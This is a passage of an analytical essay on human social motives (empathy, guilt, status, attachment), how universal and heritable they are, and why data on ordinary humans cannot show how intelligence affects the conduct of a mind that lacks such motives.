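Pasalich and colleagues explain such findings partly through attachment theory. Long separation can make a child stop seeking comfort and become detached, and children who suffer repeated trauma may learn to switch off their feelings. If this is right, attachment is both a motive and part of how empathy and guilt develop. People inherit some of their capacity for caring (see "Why nearly all humans share these motives"), but that capacity seems to need a caregiver's response to develop normally.

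### How a brain could build such motives

Genes build the brain before a person has met anyone. Everything the person later knows about other people consists of learned patterns, which the genes could not have labeled in advance. In one of Byrnes's examples, Rita, an acquaintance, makes a remark about politics that seems to imply the listener is stupid. A pattern of activity in the listener's brain represents this, and the listener feels hurt. Byrnes asks how an inborn reaction could become connected to that pattern.

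Byrnes is confident about the foundations of his hypothesis, but he calls his specific proposals about social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He divides the brain into parts that learn, mainly the cortex, and older parts with inborn reactions, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The older parts issue *rewards*, internal signals that mark something as good or bad, as pain marks an injury as bad. When a reward closely follows a thought, whatever the person was thinking of comes to seem good or bad in itself. Byrnes calls the result a *desire*. Social motives would then arise as follows.

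1. Inborn detectors respond to crude signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or eye contact.
2. The learning parts find out which thoughts go with which bodily reactions. A boy who has taken a punch in the stomach winces at the thought of another.
3. The thought of someone else taking a punch is similar enough to set off a weaker wince. Because the detectors have registered another person, the older parts of the brain can treat this wince as a sign of what that person feels.
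4. The older parts convert the sign into a reward. If the person counts as a friend, their pleasure feels good and their pain feels bad. If they count as an enemy, it is the other way round. The more important the encounter seems, the stronger the reward.

Byrnes uses *sympathy reward* to mean the reward people get from a friend's pleasure and the displeasure they get from a friend's pain. *Approval reward* is the same response when the friend's good or bad feelings are about oneself. It needs no separate mechanism, because people attend most strongly to others at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about them. Both kinds of reward can come from thought alone. *Social drives 1* (2025) compares this with knowing a large spider is in the room, which is unpleasant even with one's eyes shut. Someone can therefore feel for a friend in another country, or take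 pride in a kindness that nobody witnessed.

On this account, nobody is born wanting status as such. Status is an abstract idea about how a whole group regards someone, and Byrnes thinks genes cannot specify such an idea in a brain that learns its concepts from scratch. They can produce a response to how a person one is thinking about seems to feel. Seeking prestige, avoiding blame and following norms would all develop from that response, and none of them would be a secret means to another. Byrnes once treated the wish to be liked or admired as a separate inborn drive but has since changed his mind. He also points out that people sometimes defend a principle when they expect everyone to despise them for it, which pride explains better than a calculation about status does.

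Concern for status is still a social motive on this view, since a learned desire can be a final goal. But Byrnes's account covers little of attachment, because he expects love and loneliness to have separate circuits. It covers guilt only in part. He remarks that he feels guilty mainly when he imagines a friend's disappointment, which fits approval reward. The driver who scraped a stranger's car would presumably also feel displeasure from sympathy reward.

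Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has yet identified the groups of cells that would classify people as friends or enemies. If one circuit produces both compassion and the wish for admiration, people strong in one should be strong in the other, but his impression is that the two vary fairly independently. He suggests that some people react mainly to eye contact and direct address, when others are thinking about them, and so learn to want approval more than they learn compassion. That is possible, but this kind of explanation could fit almost any pattern, which makes the account hard to refute.

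One reader of *Social drives 1* commented that people can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still opposing his side, which a simple switch between friend and enemy does not predict. USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, reports an experiment in which people came to care more about someone whose happiness the experimenters had linked to a reward for them. This supports the idea that caring can grow from reward, but the caring lasted after the rewards stopped. Byrnes thinks people soon unlearn a desire that no longer predicts reward, so he would have to say that sympathy reward had replaced the original reward by then.

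If motives depend on particular inborn signals, a mind without those signals might learn everything about people and still not care about them. Byrnes applies this idea to artificial minds (see "Whether AI systems acquire human motives in training").

### A found wallet

Suppose a woman finds a wallet on a park bench, with nobody in sight. It contains $90, a door key and a card with the owner's name and email address.

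She can work out by reasoning alone how to reach the owner, what the key is probably for, what the owner would pay to have it back and how likely it is that anyone saw her. But none of this determines what she should do until she wants something. If she wants only money, she will keep the cash unless she expects a larger reward or thinks she might get caught.

Empathy makes her think of the owner, who may be standing outside a locked door, and makes that thought unpleasant. She could end the unpleasantness by returning the wallet or by thinking about something else, which is easier when the owner is only a name on a card. Guilt affects her before she has done anything wrong, because she expects to feel bad for some time if she takes the money and causes the owner's loss.

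Concern for status makes her want to do something she would be proud to tell her friends about, and avoid anything she would hate them to hear. Byrnes argues that approval reward has some influence even if she is certain nobody will find out, because imagining their disapproval is itself unpleasant, though he allows that the influence may be very small. If her friends would laugh at her for handing back $90, the same concern gives her a reason to keep it.

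Attachment gives her no reason to return a stranger's money. If the name on the card were her brother's, she would not even consider keeping it. But attachment might be her strongest reason to keep a stranger's money if her own child needed shoes.

In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at the counters of banks, hotels, museums and other places in 40 countries, then counted how many of the staff contacted the owner. About 40% did so when the wallet had no money in it, and 51% when it held the equivalent of about $13. In the United States, Britain and Poland, some wallets held about $94, and 72% of the staff who received those contacted the owner. If people cared only about money, they would have contacted the owner less often when the wallet held more.

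In those three countries the researchers also left the key out of some of the wallets that held money. A key is valuable only to its owner, and staff were about nine percentage points more likely to report a wallet that contained one, which suggests some concern for the owner. Empathy does not so easily explain why extra cash made staff more likely to report a wallet. Cohn and his co-authors think that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves, an explanation that involves guilt and self-respect. Fear of getting caught may also have played some part, since the person who handed in the wallet could in principle come back.

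A cleverer finder would be better at all the reasoning. If the wallet held no card, she might trace the owner from a receipt or a gym pass. If she wanted to keep the money, she would be quicker to notice that no camera covered the bench.

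## Why nearly all humans share these motives

Children who receive ordinary care nearly always develop some empathy, guilt, attachment and concern for status, whichever country they grow up in. The reason isn't obvious, because no two people except identical twins have the same genes, and one might expect the capacity for guilt to run in some families and not others, as red hair does.

In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides explain why that is unlikely. They discuss *complex adaptations*, features such as the eye or the liver that have many interdependent parts and spread because they helped people, or their relatives, to reproduce. They expect much of the mind to consist of such features. Their argument has four steps.

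1. A complex adaptation takes many genes to build, often hundreds or thousands.
2. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes. A child gets a more or less random half of each parent's, so a good combination in a mother does not pass intact to her daughter.
3. If many of the necessary genes were uncommon, hardly anyone would inherit the full set, and part of a set would be useless or harmful.
4. A complex adaptation can therefore last only if nearly everyone carries nearly all of its genes.

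The differences between men and women are compatible with a shared genetic design. Their different organs take thousands of genes to build, but both sexes carry the instructions for both sets. If only women carried the genes for a womb and only men carried the genes for testes, their children would inherit a jumble of both. A gene on the Y chromosome switches between the two sets of instructions. In alligators, the temperature of the egg does this.

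Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, illustrates step 3 with a calculation in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). He imagines a mechanism that needs six genes, each carried by 10% of people and inherited independently. The chance that one person has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A gene that helps only alongside the other five would then do its carriers almost no good, so natural selection would hardly spread it unless the other five were already common.

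| People who carry each gene | People with all 6 genes | People with all 100 genes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in a million | practically nobody |
| 50% | 1 in 64 | practically nobody |
| 90% | 53% | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 94% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Evolution avoids this problem by adding genes one at a time. Gene A is useful alone and spreads until nearly everyone has it, then gene B spreads because it improves on A, and so on. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay correctly pointed out that B can start to spread before nearly everyone has A, as long as B does no harm to people without A. But if 20% of people carry A, B has only a fifth of its full advantage on average, and both genes still end up in nearly everyone.

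Yudkowsky concludes that all humans must be "very nearly clones", so Einstein's brain must have had almost the same design as a village idiot's, unless the idiot had a mutation that disabled something. One reader replied that differences between humans still look enormous to other humans, but Yudkowsky, like Bostrom, is comparing people with the whole range of possible minds. His reasoning applies only to creatures that evolve by sexual reproduction. As a commenter on the essay points out, engineers can change many parts of a design at once, so the minds they build need not resemble one another or us.

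The argument also depends on the motives being complex adaptations or resulting from them, and nobody understands the circuits behind guilt well enough to list their parts. Some of the motives may not be adaptations themselves. In Byrnes's account, for instance, the wish for admiration develops from a simpler inborn response to other people's feelings. But a by-product of a universal adaptation will usually be universal too. Tooby and Cosmides note that all human bones are white, although evolution favoured them for being rigid.

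### What can still vary

Genes can still change how strongly a shared mechanism works. Tooby and Cosmides use aggression as an example. Suppose everyone inherits the same mechanism for getting angry, but genes affect how easily it is triggered. Some people would have a "shorter fuse" than others and would tend to pass it on to their children, but everyone would have the mechanism. Guilt could vary in the same way, so that one person feels guilty about forgetting a birthday and another only about something as serious as wrecking a friend's car.

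Tooby and Cosmides expect a great deal of this kind of variation and attribute it largely to disease. Parasites breed far faster than people and adapt to common proteins, so people with unusual proteins have an advantage. Natural selection therefore preserves many versions of the same genes. Tooby and Cosmides compare the result to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites from the wooden house cannot infest the other two, but the layout is the same in all three. Because proteins also build and run the brain, this variety causes slight differences in people's tastes, talents and temperaments.

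Circumstances can also adjust the mechanisms. A child who gets hurt whenever he is peaceful may become quicker to fight than an identical twin raised in a gentler neighbourhood.

A single mutation can also disable a mechanism that took hundreds of genes to build. In phenylketonuria, for example, one faulty gene leads to brain damage unless doctors treat the disorder. Selection removes such mutations slowly while new ones keep appearing, so at any time some people should have a badly impaired mechanism, and they may be hard to spot. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that about 2% of people may be unable to recognise faces, with milder cases in between, and that most of the 2% go unnoticed because they have learned to get by. Someone with very little empathy might go unnoticed in a similar way.

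New complex adaptations are much less likely. *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, a disputed book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, rejects the idea that all human populations have the same psychology. But according to *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, a summary of the book, even Cochran and Harpending accept that the past 50,000 years were probably too short for such adaptations, though long enough for smaller changes.

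The remaining exception is a variant that helps its carriers only while it is rare. For example, predators learn to look for the usual colour of their prey, so an animal of an unusual colour is more likely to survive until its colour becomes common too. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*, and it can keep several variants in a population indefinitely.

### Sociopathy as a strategy

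The psychologist Linda Mealey proposed that dishonesty can persist in the same way. In *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995), she uses "sociopathy" for roughly what others call psychopathy. She cites estimates that 3–4% of men and fewer than 1% of women are sociopaths, and that sociopaths make up about a fifth of American prisoners.

Her explanation of why most people have social emotions resembles Trivers's account of guilt, except that in hers a cheat loses the trust of everyone who hears about the betrayal, not just the partner. Feelings also show in people's faces and voices, which helps others judge whom to trust. But once people rely on those signs, anyone who can fake them has an advantage.

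Faking works best when hardly anyone does it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cheat gains four units more than an honest person when nobody is on guard, and that each percentage point of cheats in the population makes people warier and reduces this advantage by one unit. If 2% of people are cheats, they still do better than honest people and leave more children, so their share grows. If 6% are cheats, they do worse and their share falls. The share of cheats settles at 4%, where they do as well as honest people.

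Mealey distinguishes two kinds of sociopathy. People with *primary* sociopathy lack the social emotions, mainly for genetic reasons, and she expects a small, steady percentage of them in every culture. People with *secondary* sociopathy have a milder predisposition and become antisocial in response to early-life conditions, so she expects their numbers to vary from place to place. She thinks the predisposition is a continuum, and that many ordinary people show traces of it when cheating benefits them enough.

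This fits the universality argument only in part. A sociopathic design with its own large set of genes could not last, because reproduction would break up the set. A single genetic switch could last, and so could many small genetic differences that together reduce guilt and empathy. But Tooby and Cosmides expected genetic switches between personalities to be rare, since a child who adjusts to his surroundings should do better than one whose strategy is fixed at conception. That makes secondary sociopathy easier to explain than primary sociopathy.

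Crusio (1995), in *The sociopathy of sociobiology*, called Mealey's evolutionary reasoning logically flawed and accused her of overinterpreting the evidence for a genetic contribution to sociopathy. That evidence included twin studies in which genes accounted for about 60% of the variation in repeated property crime. But a burglar may still feel guilt, and Mealey acknowledges that the diagnosis of sociopathy often rests partly on a criminal record. In a later comment, *The sociobiology of sociopathy* (2004), Crusio argued that at least one other hypothesis explains her data equally well.

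*Putting cognition into sociopathy* (1995) disputes Linda Mealey's assumption that children acquire morality through punishment. According to the paper, the evidence suggests that they learn best by paying attention to the victims of wrongdoing, often at school and with friends. A child unmoved by other people's distress would learn little this way, so sociopathy could result from impaired empathy rather than an evolved strategy of deceit.

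The evolutionary part of Mealey's theory is the hardest to test. It requires that, in the past, sociopaths left more children than other people when they were rare and fewer when they were common. Figures on crime and prevalence cannot show this, since a steady supply of harmful mutations and bad childhoods might produce similar numbers. For the argument about intelligence and morality, the cause matters less than the fact that a small minority of people have very weak social emotions.

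### How heritable empathy is

Twin studies estimate how much of the difference between people is due to genes. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar conditions but identical twins are more alike in some trait, genes are the likely reason.

*Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* reports that parents' ratings of their children's empathy correlated at .75 between identical twins and .42 between fraternal twins. Doubling the gap gives a rough estimate that genes account for 66% of the variation in ratings. In the study's fuller statistical model, genes account for 59%, with a plausible range of 39–79%, and the home the twins share accounts for about 15%. For helpful behaviour, the model attributes 45% to genes and nothing to the shared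 home. Parents may see identical twins as more alike than they are, which would make the genetic share look too large.

*The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy* (2020) combines results from many twin studies and puts the heritability of affective empathy at 48% (range 41–51%) and that of cognitive empathy at 27% (18–36%). An earlier meta-analysis, described in *Dopamine D4 receptor polymorphism and sex interact to predict children's affective knowledge*, put the heritability of empathy as a whole at 35%. The home also seems to matter more for understanding emotions than for sharing them. In the 2020 review, the environment that twins share accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores on tests of cognitive empathy. Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019), in *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition*, tested how well 344 seven-year-old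 Israeli twins recognised emotions in faces and voices and found no sign of heritability.

*Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* looked for genes that affect empathy by comparing the DNA of 46,861 customers of the testing company 23andMe with their answers to an empathy questionnaire. Common genetic variants together explained about 11% of the differences in their scores. No single variant passed the threshold for statistical significance, as one would expect if many genes each had a very small effect. The 11% figure is far below the twin estimates, perhaps because the method largely misses rare variants or because the twin estimates are too high.

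Heritability is the share of the *differences* within a group that genetic differences explain, so none of these percentages measures how much of a person's empathy is inborn. Tooby and Cosmides point out that the heritability of having two legs is zero, because practically everyone is born with two, even though genes build legs. They describe such features as inherited but not heritable. A heritability of 48% for affective empathy therefore does not mean that anyone lacks it, or even that people differ much in it, since a trait can be highly heritable when the differences are tiny.

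### Inborn or learned

Some AI researchers think that people learn most of their values. Alex Turner, who works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, observes in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that it is hard to find where a trained artificial neural network stores its concept of a tree. It would be just as hard for genes to target a particular concept in a brain, as in Byrnes's example of the insulting remark about politics. If that is right, genes cannot simply wire fear to the concept of death, or directly build in many other values.

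Turner and Quintin Pope built *shard theory* partly on this idea. In their theory, genes supply a learning system and some fairly simple reward signals. When a thought or action leads to reward, the brain becomes more likely to repeat it in similar situations. People's values are the many separate habits of wanting, or shards, that build up this way.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, replied that this comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. In *The heritability of human values*, he argues that genetic differences explain a large part of the differences in adults' values, while the family they grew up in explains much less. He also thinks Turner's difficulty would equally rule out genes building a spine, since they never inspect the finished spine either. Genetic variants produce slightly different bodies and brains, and the variants that work better spread, whether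 or not anybody can follow the steps in between.

Miller is right that evolution can favour people who fear death or love their children without any gene having to locate those concepts. But shard theory is about how a brain acquires such values during one person's life, and heritability is poor evidence about that. Every word in a person's vocabulary is learned, for example, yet vocabulary size is partly heritable. Likewise, genes that made sympathy more rewarding for some children than for others would produce heritable differences in learned values. One commenter on Miller's essay agreed that human values are largely genetic but objected that Miller's statistic could not support his claims. Another suggested that genes could dispose people to fear death indirectly, by affecting how they learn.

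The middle position, that the signals are inborn and the values are learned, seems the most plausible, and Tooby and Cosmides would accept much of it. They argue that evolved mechanisms depend on reliably present features of the environment, and that learning itself needs inborn procedures. On any of these views, humans share these motives partly because they share the experiences of childhood. Nearly every child has had someone to cling to and other children to quarrel with, and the children from Romanian institutions, including those in Bucharest, show what can happen when care is missing.

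### Guilt and giving across cultures

If the motives depend on shared genes and common features of childhood, they should appear in every society, though not necessarily with equal force. *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho, Soraperra and colleagues, 2025) tested this for guilt. The study had 7,978 participants, with 371 to 466 in each country, according to Molho's summary, *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*. The countries included Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt, India, Indonesia, China, Brazil, Germany and the United States.

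Each participant chose between a more selfish and a more generous way of dividing real money with a stranger. The experiment had three versions.

- **Full information, in private.** Participants saw what each choice would mean for the stranger.
- **Hidden information.** They could find this out at no cost or choose not to know.
- **Full information, in public.** They also knew that their choice would appear online for all participants to see.

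In every country, people chose the generous option less often when they could avoid knowing how their choice would affect the stranger. This suggests that some people avoid knowing because they expect to feel guilty, since someone who didn't care about strangers would have no reason to prefer ignorance. A questionnaire about imagined offences, such as lying or damaging property, supports this explanation, because people who were more prone to guilt than shame responded more strongly to full information. But countries with more guilt-prone populations did not respond more strongly than others. The size of the effect differed between countries, and Molho says the reasons are still unknown.

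Making choices public had almost no effect, even on people prone to shame. But the observers were anonymous strangers, and Molho and colleagues suspect that people would care more about observers who could affect their reputation. This may explain why the result differs from that of the Michigan voting experiment, in which people voted because their neighbours would know. The newer study therefore gives little information about whether concern for status is equally strong everywhere.

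Researchers disagree about how much generosity varies between societies. Molho's summary cites a review that stresses large differences in cooperation and fairness, and a meta-analysis of 1,506 studies in 70 societies that found little variation in cooperation with strangers after accounting for differences in the studies' methods. Participants in all this research had agreed to play games for researchers, and people in remote communities are probably underrepresented. Even when the strength of a response varies between societies, its direction can stay the same, as it did in the 20 countries.

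Current knowledge of human genetics gives little reason to expect some peoples to lack a motive altogether. Tooby and Cosmides cite estimates that about 85% of human genetic variation lies within a single tribe or nation, 8% between tribes or nations of the same "race" and 7% between "races". Groups have nearly all the same gene variants and differ mostly in how common each one is. They could still differ in the average strength of a motive, because of either these genetic differences or culture.

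### What "constant" can mean

Social motives vary among humans. Affective empathy differs from person to person, and genes account for perhaps half of the difference. Nearly everyone has the mechanisms behind these motives, but genes and upbringing make them stronger in some people than in others. In the fertiliser trial from the start of the argument, this would mean that every field got some water, but some got much less than others and a few were almost dry.

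Even those few people differ from a mind that never had such machinery. Mealey follows a theory in which everyone, sociopaths included, has basic emotions such as fear, anger and disgust. A man who felt no guilt would still have a human body and most of the human brain, so he would still get hungry, fear injury and want sex. He would probably have grown up among people who fed him and perhaps loved him, and he would need other people's cooperation for almost everything he wanted.

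## How a shared motive limits what the data can show

In the fertiliser trial, every field got water, so nobody could learn what the fertiliser does in a drought. A short equation shows how far studies of intelligence have the same problem, and how much it helps if some fields get a little less water than others:

*M* = *a* + *b·I* + *c·S* + *d·I·S* + error

Here *M* is a person's moral behaviour, as measured by a study, and *I* is their intelligence. Both are in standard deviations from the average, so someone with *I* = 1 has an IQ of about 115. *S* is the strength of their social motives, on a scale where a typical human has 1 and a mind without social motives has 0. The error term covers everything else that affects conduct. Combining empathy, guilt, concern for status and attachment into one number is crude, but using four numbers would only add unknowns.

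The other letters are unknown constants. A mind with average intelligence and no social motives behaves at level *a*, and typical social motives raise that level by *c*. An extra standard deviation of intelligence changes conduct by *b* in a mind without social motives. Typical social motives add *d*, the interaction, to that effect. For any given *S*, the effect of intelligence is *b* + *d·S*, the slope of the line relating conduct to intelligence.

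If *S* is 1 for everyone in a study, the equation shrinks to

*M* = (*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*)·*I* + error

The study can estimate the two sums in brackets. It cannot split either of them into its parts.

### Two cases with the same human data

Suppose a study of typical humans finds a slope of 0.20, an invented figure similar to the .29 found in the Chinese student study. In case A, the slope is 0.20 at every value of *S*, perhaps because intelligence helps any agent see that honesty usually benefits it. In case B, the slope is −0.10 + 0.30·*S*. Here intelligence makes agents better at getting what they want, so kind people help more effectively and an agent that cares about nobody gets better at cheating.

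Both cases give 0.20 among typical humans. At *S* = 0, case A gives +0.20 and case B gives −0.10, so a cleverer mind without social motives would behave better in case A and worse in case B. Any other values of *b* and *d* that add up to 0.20 would fit the human data equally well. If *b* were 0.50 and *d* were −0.30, intelligence would improve behavior most in a mind without social motives.

The sum *a* + *c* also hides how badly a mind without social motives might behave to begin with. Suppose case A is true and typical social motives improve conduct by two standard deviations. A mind without them would need *I* = 10, or an IQ of 250, to behave as well as an average person. No test measures an IQ that high, and nobody knows whether the slope would stay the same at that level. So even if intelligence improved conduct at the human rate in every possible mind, a very intelligent mind without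 social motives could still behave worse than the average person.

### Why more people and twins do not help

A slope in these units has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 1 divided by the square root of the sample size. This is 0.10 for 100 people, 0.01 for 10,000, and less than 0.001 for the 1.2 million people in the Swedish registers. But a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of *b* + *d*. Cases A and B predict the same data for typical humans, so no sample of them, however large, could favour either case.

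*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) defines a quantity as *identifiable* if any two models that satisfy the same assumptions and predict the same data must also give the same value for that quantity. Cases A and B predict the same data but give different slopes at *S* = 0, so that slope is not identifiable from data on typical humans.

Larger samples close some gaps. A medical trial with 50 patients may include nobody over 80 by chance, but one with 50,000 probably will include someone that old. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) allows a trial's result to be applied to other people only if every relevant kind of person in the new population would eventually appear in the trial as it grew. A study that recruits typical humans will never include a mind with no social motives, however large it gets. According to *Bayesian Propensity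 Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026), researchers facing such a gap must either add assumptions or ask about a narrower population.

Comparing twins, as the Swedish study did, solves a different problem. If both twins have the same *S*, it removes the *c·S* part of the equation, which would make intelligence look too beneficial if clever people tended to come from kinder families. The difference in the twins' conduct (apart from error) is then

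(*b* + *d·S*) × (the difference in their intelligence)

so *b* and *d* are still stuck together.

Twins also differ less from each other in their motives than unrelated people do. The typical gap between twins is the gap between unrelated children multiplied by the square root of 1 minus the correlation between twins. Based on the childhood twin study described earlier, identical twins would differ in empathy about half as much as unrelated children, and fraternal twins about three-quarters as much. Comparing twins is the best way to remove the influence of families, but it also removes much of the variation in motives that could show what motives do.

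Researchers could address this by sorting the twin pairs by empathy. If intelligence made less difference between twins in unempathetic pairs than in empathetic ones, that would be evidence for something like case B. But they would need an empathy score for each pair, and the Swedish registers don't include one.

### When the motive varies a little

Real people do differ in their social motives. Suppose *S* runs from 0.8 to 1.2, and researchers recruit one group at each end. In case A, both groups have a slope of 0.20. In case B, the slopes are 0.14 and 0.26. The number of people needed to detect that difference comes from a standard calculation:

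1. Each group's slope has a standard error of about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of people in the group.
2. The difference between the two slopes has a standard error of about √(2/*n*).
3. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (what statisticians call 80% power), the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors.
4. The true difference is 0.12. Setting 0.12 = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) gives an *n* of about 1,100.

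A study with 1,100 people per group is feasible, so the human data could in principle reveal an interaction. But the calculation assumes that researchers measure everything perfectly and fill the two groups from opposite ends of the range of *S*. If they recruited people without selecting on *S*, and *S* had a standard deviation of 0.1, they would need about 8,700 people in all. If their empathy questionnaire were so unreliable that the groups really averaged 0.9 and 1.1, the difference between the slopes would halve and they would need four times as many people, about 4,400 per group.

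Such questionnaires also have no zero point, so the least empathetic tenth of a sample could have an *S* of 0.8 or 0.3 and get the same scores. A study could find that intelligence improves conduct less among unempathetic people, but it would not show how close their *S* was to zero.

Even with perfect measurement, detecting an interaction is much easier than estimating the slope at *S* = 0. In case B, the slope falls by 0.12 as *S* goes from 1.2 to 0.8. If it keeps falling at that rate, it will drop another 0.24 and reach −0.10 at zero. But extrapolating that far magnifies any error in the two measured slopes. With 1,100 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the slope at zero would run from about −0.31 to +0.11. The study could distinguish case B from case A and still not show whether more intelligence makes a mind without social motives better or worse. To have an 80% chance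 of showing that the slope at zero was negative, it would need about 10,200 people per group.

### A change below the ordinary range

All of this assumes that the slope changes at a constant rate, and it may not. Dry soil makes fertiliser more likely to burn a plant's roots, but a field with 80% of its usual rain may respond to fertiliser normally. In Case C, the slope is 0.20 whenever *S* is at least 0.5, and below that it falls steadily to −0.10.

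| Strength of social motives (*S*) | Slope in case A | Slope in case B | Slope in case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Cases A and C are identical between 0.8 and 1.2, so a study of a million people in that range that found no interaction would be good evidence against case B but no evidence against case C. The slope could also follow case B down to 0.5 and then level off at 0.05. A clear interaction among ordinary people would then wrongly suggest a negative slope at zero. Only data from people with an *S* well below 0.5 could settle the question, if there are enough of them and researchers can find them.

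The political scientists King and Zeng (2006) describe the general problem in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*. Suppose a statistical model estimates how much a US president's approval falls when inflation rises by two percentage points. The same model will also produce an estimate, with a confidence interval, for a rise of 200 points. That interval will be wider, but it assumes the model is right, and no data exist that far out to check it. King and Zeng conclude that looking for a better model is futile in such a case without better data, better theory or a different question.

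They also prove a limit on how much two models can disagree. If two models agree where the data are, the gap between them elsewhere is at most the distance from the data multiplied by the sum of their maximum rates of change. The slope is constant in case A and changes by at most 0.60 per unit of *S* in case C. A mind without social motives is one unit from a typical human, so the two cases could differ there by at most 0.60, and they actually differ by 0.30.

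A limit like this would be useful to anyone with good reason to think the slope changes slowly. If the slope changed by no more than 0.15 per unit of *S*, for instance, it would have to be between 0.05 and 0.35 at *S* = 0, and intelligence would improve conduct even without social motives. But the reason for believing in such a limit couldn't come from people with ordinary motives, since case C looks perfectly flat among them.

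Social scientists often overlook this. *How Much Should We Trust Estimates from Multiplicative Interaction Models?* argues that studies of interactions usually assume a constant rate of change, as case B does, and can mislead when the data include too few people at the relevant level of the other factor.

### Causes that do not vary

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made a related point about genes and environments in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). He argued that explaining the differences between people is a different task from explaining what causes a trait. If two men each lay bricks for a wall, we can count how many each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each built.

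Geneticists therefore measure heritability instead, but the estimate depends on who is in the study. As Lewontin explains, genes may account for little of the variation in a trait because they hardly affect it, or because nearly everyone has the same versions of the genes that matter, as with the genes that build legs. The analysis of variance, the standard method for dividing up variation, gives the same result either way.

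Social motives could be an extreme example. If everyone had an *S* of 1, social motives would explain none of the differences in people's conduct, even if *c* were very large and nobody would help anyone without them. Ranking the causes of kindness by how much variation they explain would then put social motives last.

The same warning applies to intelligence. With a slope of 0.20 in both groups, intelligence explains 4% of the variation in conduct in the general population but only about 1% among students whose intelligence varies half as much. *Epidemiology in a changing world* makes the same point about disease, noting that a factor can raise the risk of an illness equally in two populations and still explain different shares of the variation in each.

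Phenylketonuria, the genetic disorder mentioned earlier, shows how researchers can miss a cause that everyone shares. In about one newborn in 12,000, a faulty gene leaves the body unable to process phenylalanine, a component of the protein in ordinary food, and an untreated child is likely to become severely intellectually disabled. In a country where all children ate ordinary food, the gene would explain all the differences in who developed the disability, and diet would explain none of them. A researcher might well conclude that food played no part. But children with the faulty gene can grow up healthy if they eat a low-phenylalanine diet from soon after birth.

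In the equation, the faulty gene takes the place of intelligence, and phenylalanine that of social motives. The gene does almost no harm without phenylalanine, so *b* is close to zero and *d* is nearly the whole effect. A survey of children on ordinary food could only measure *b* + *d*, however many children it included. To learn that *b* was close to zero, somebody had to change the diet. Lewontin makes the same point with the wider group of disorders that includes phenylketonuria. These disorders would be incurable if a trait that is entirely heritable in one environment could never change in another.

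Lewontin allows one exception, when the effects of two causes simply add up. Each cause then has the same effect whatever the level of the other, and a study done in one setting applies everywhere. Case A is like this because *d* is zero. But he thinks scientists assume additivity far too readily. Some regard it as the simplest hypothesis, which he calls a prejudice. Others find only small interactions in their own data and feel reassured, although data from a narrow range of conditions usually understate how large interactions are over the full range. He illustrates such interactions with an older experiment in which researchers raised fruit fly larvae carrying different versions of one chromosome at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. The versions that survived best at one temperature were often not the best at another.

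Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, agrees that the problem exists but thinks Lewontin's examples obscure it by mixing up average effects, such as the difference between two farms, with measurable factors, such as rainfall. The same warning applies to *S*. Using one letter for social motives makes them look as measurable as rainfall, but no instrument gives them a value such as 0.8.

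### Carrying results to a different population

Sometimes researchers can apply a result to people unlike those they studied. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a treatment tested in Los Angeles that doctors want to use in New York, where people are older on average. Suppose (with invented figures) that the treatment helps 10% of people under 50 and 4% of older people. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are under 50, it helps 8.2% of them overall. If only 40% of people in New York are under 50, we would expect it to help 6.4% of them. The method takes the effect at each age from Los Angeles and the share of people of each age from New York.

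This only works if the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, and if the Los Angeles trial included people of every relevant age. For a mind without social motives, the method gives all the weight to the effect of intelligence at *S* = 0, which a study of ordinary humans does not measure.

Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, worked through a similar case. A clinic wants to know whether texting its patients an offer of home testing kits, instead of directions to a walk-in service, would get more of them tested for sexually transmitted infections. In the example, the only evidence is a trial of men, in which 53% of those offered kits got tested, compared with 21% of those directed to the walk-in service. But 57% of the clinic's patients are women. The original trial also included women, but Zivich and colleagues removed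 them so that they could check their answers afterwards.

The researchers compared three ways forward, and each has a counterpart in studies of intelligence:

- **Answer only for men.** The counterpart is to say that the studies apply to humans and stop there. This is safe, but it leaves the original question unanswered.
- **Assume that women respond as men do.** The counterpart is to assume that social motives make no difference to the effect of intelligence, which is case A.
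- **Add outside information about women, with a range of uncertainty.** The counterpart is to look for evidence about people with weak social motives, other animals or AI systems.

Only the third option gave the clinic an accurate answer, provided the outside information was good. Writing about the second option, Zivich and colleagues point out that leaving a factor out of an analysis amounts to guessing that its effect is exactly zero, even though it can look more cautious than guessing the effect. The same applies to anyone who extends human findings to machines without mentioning motives.

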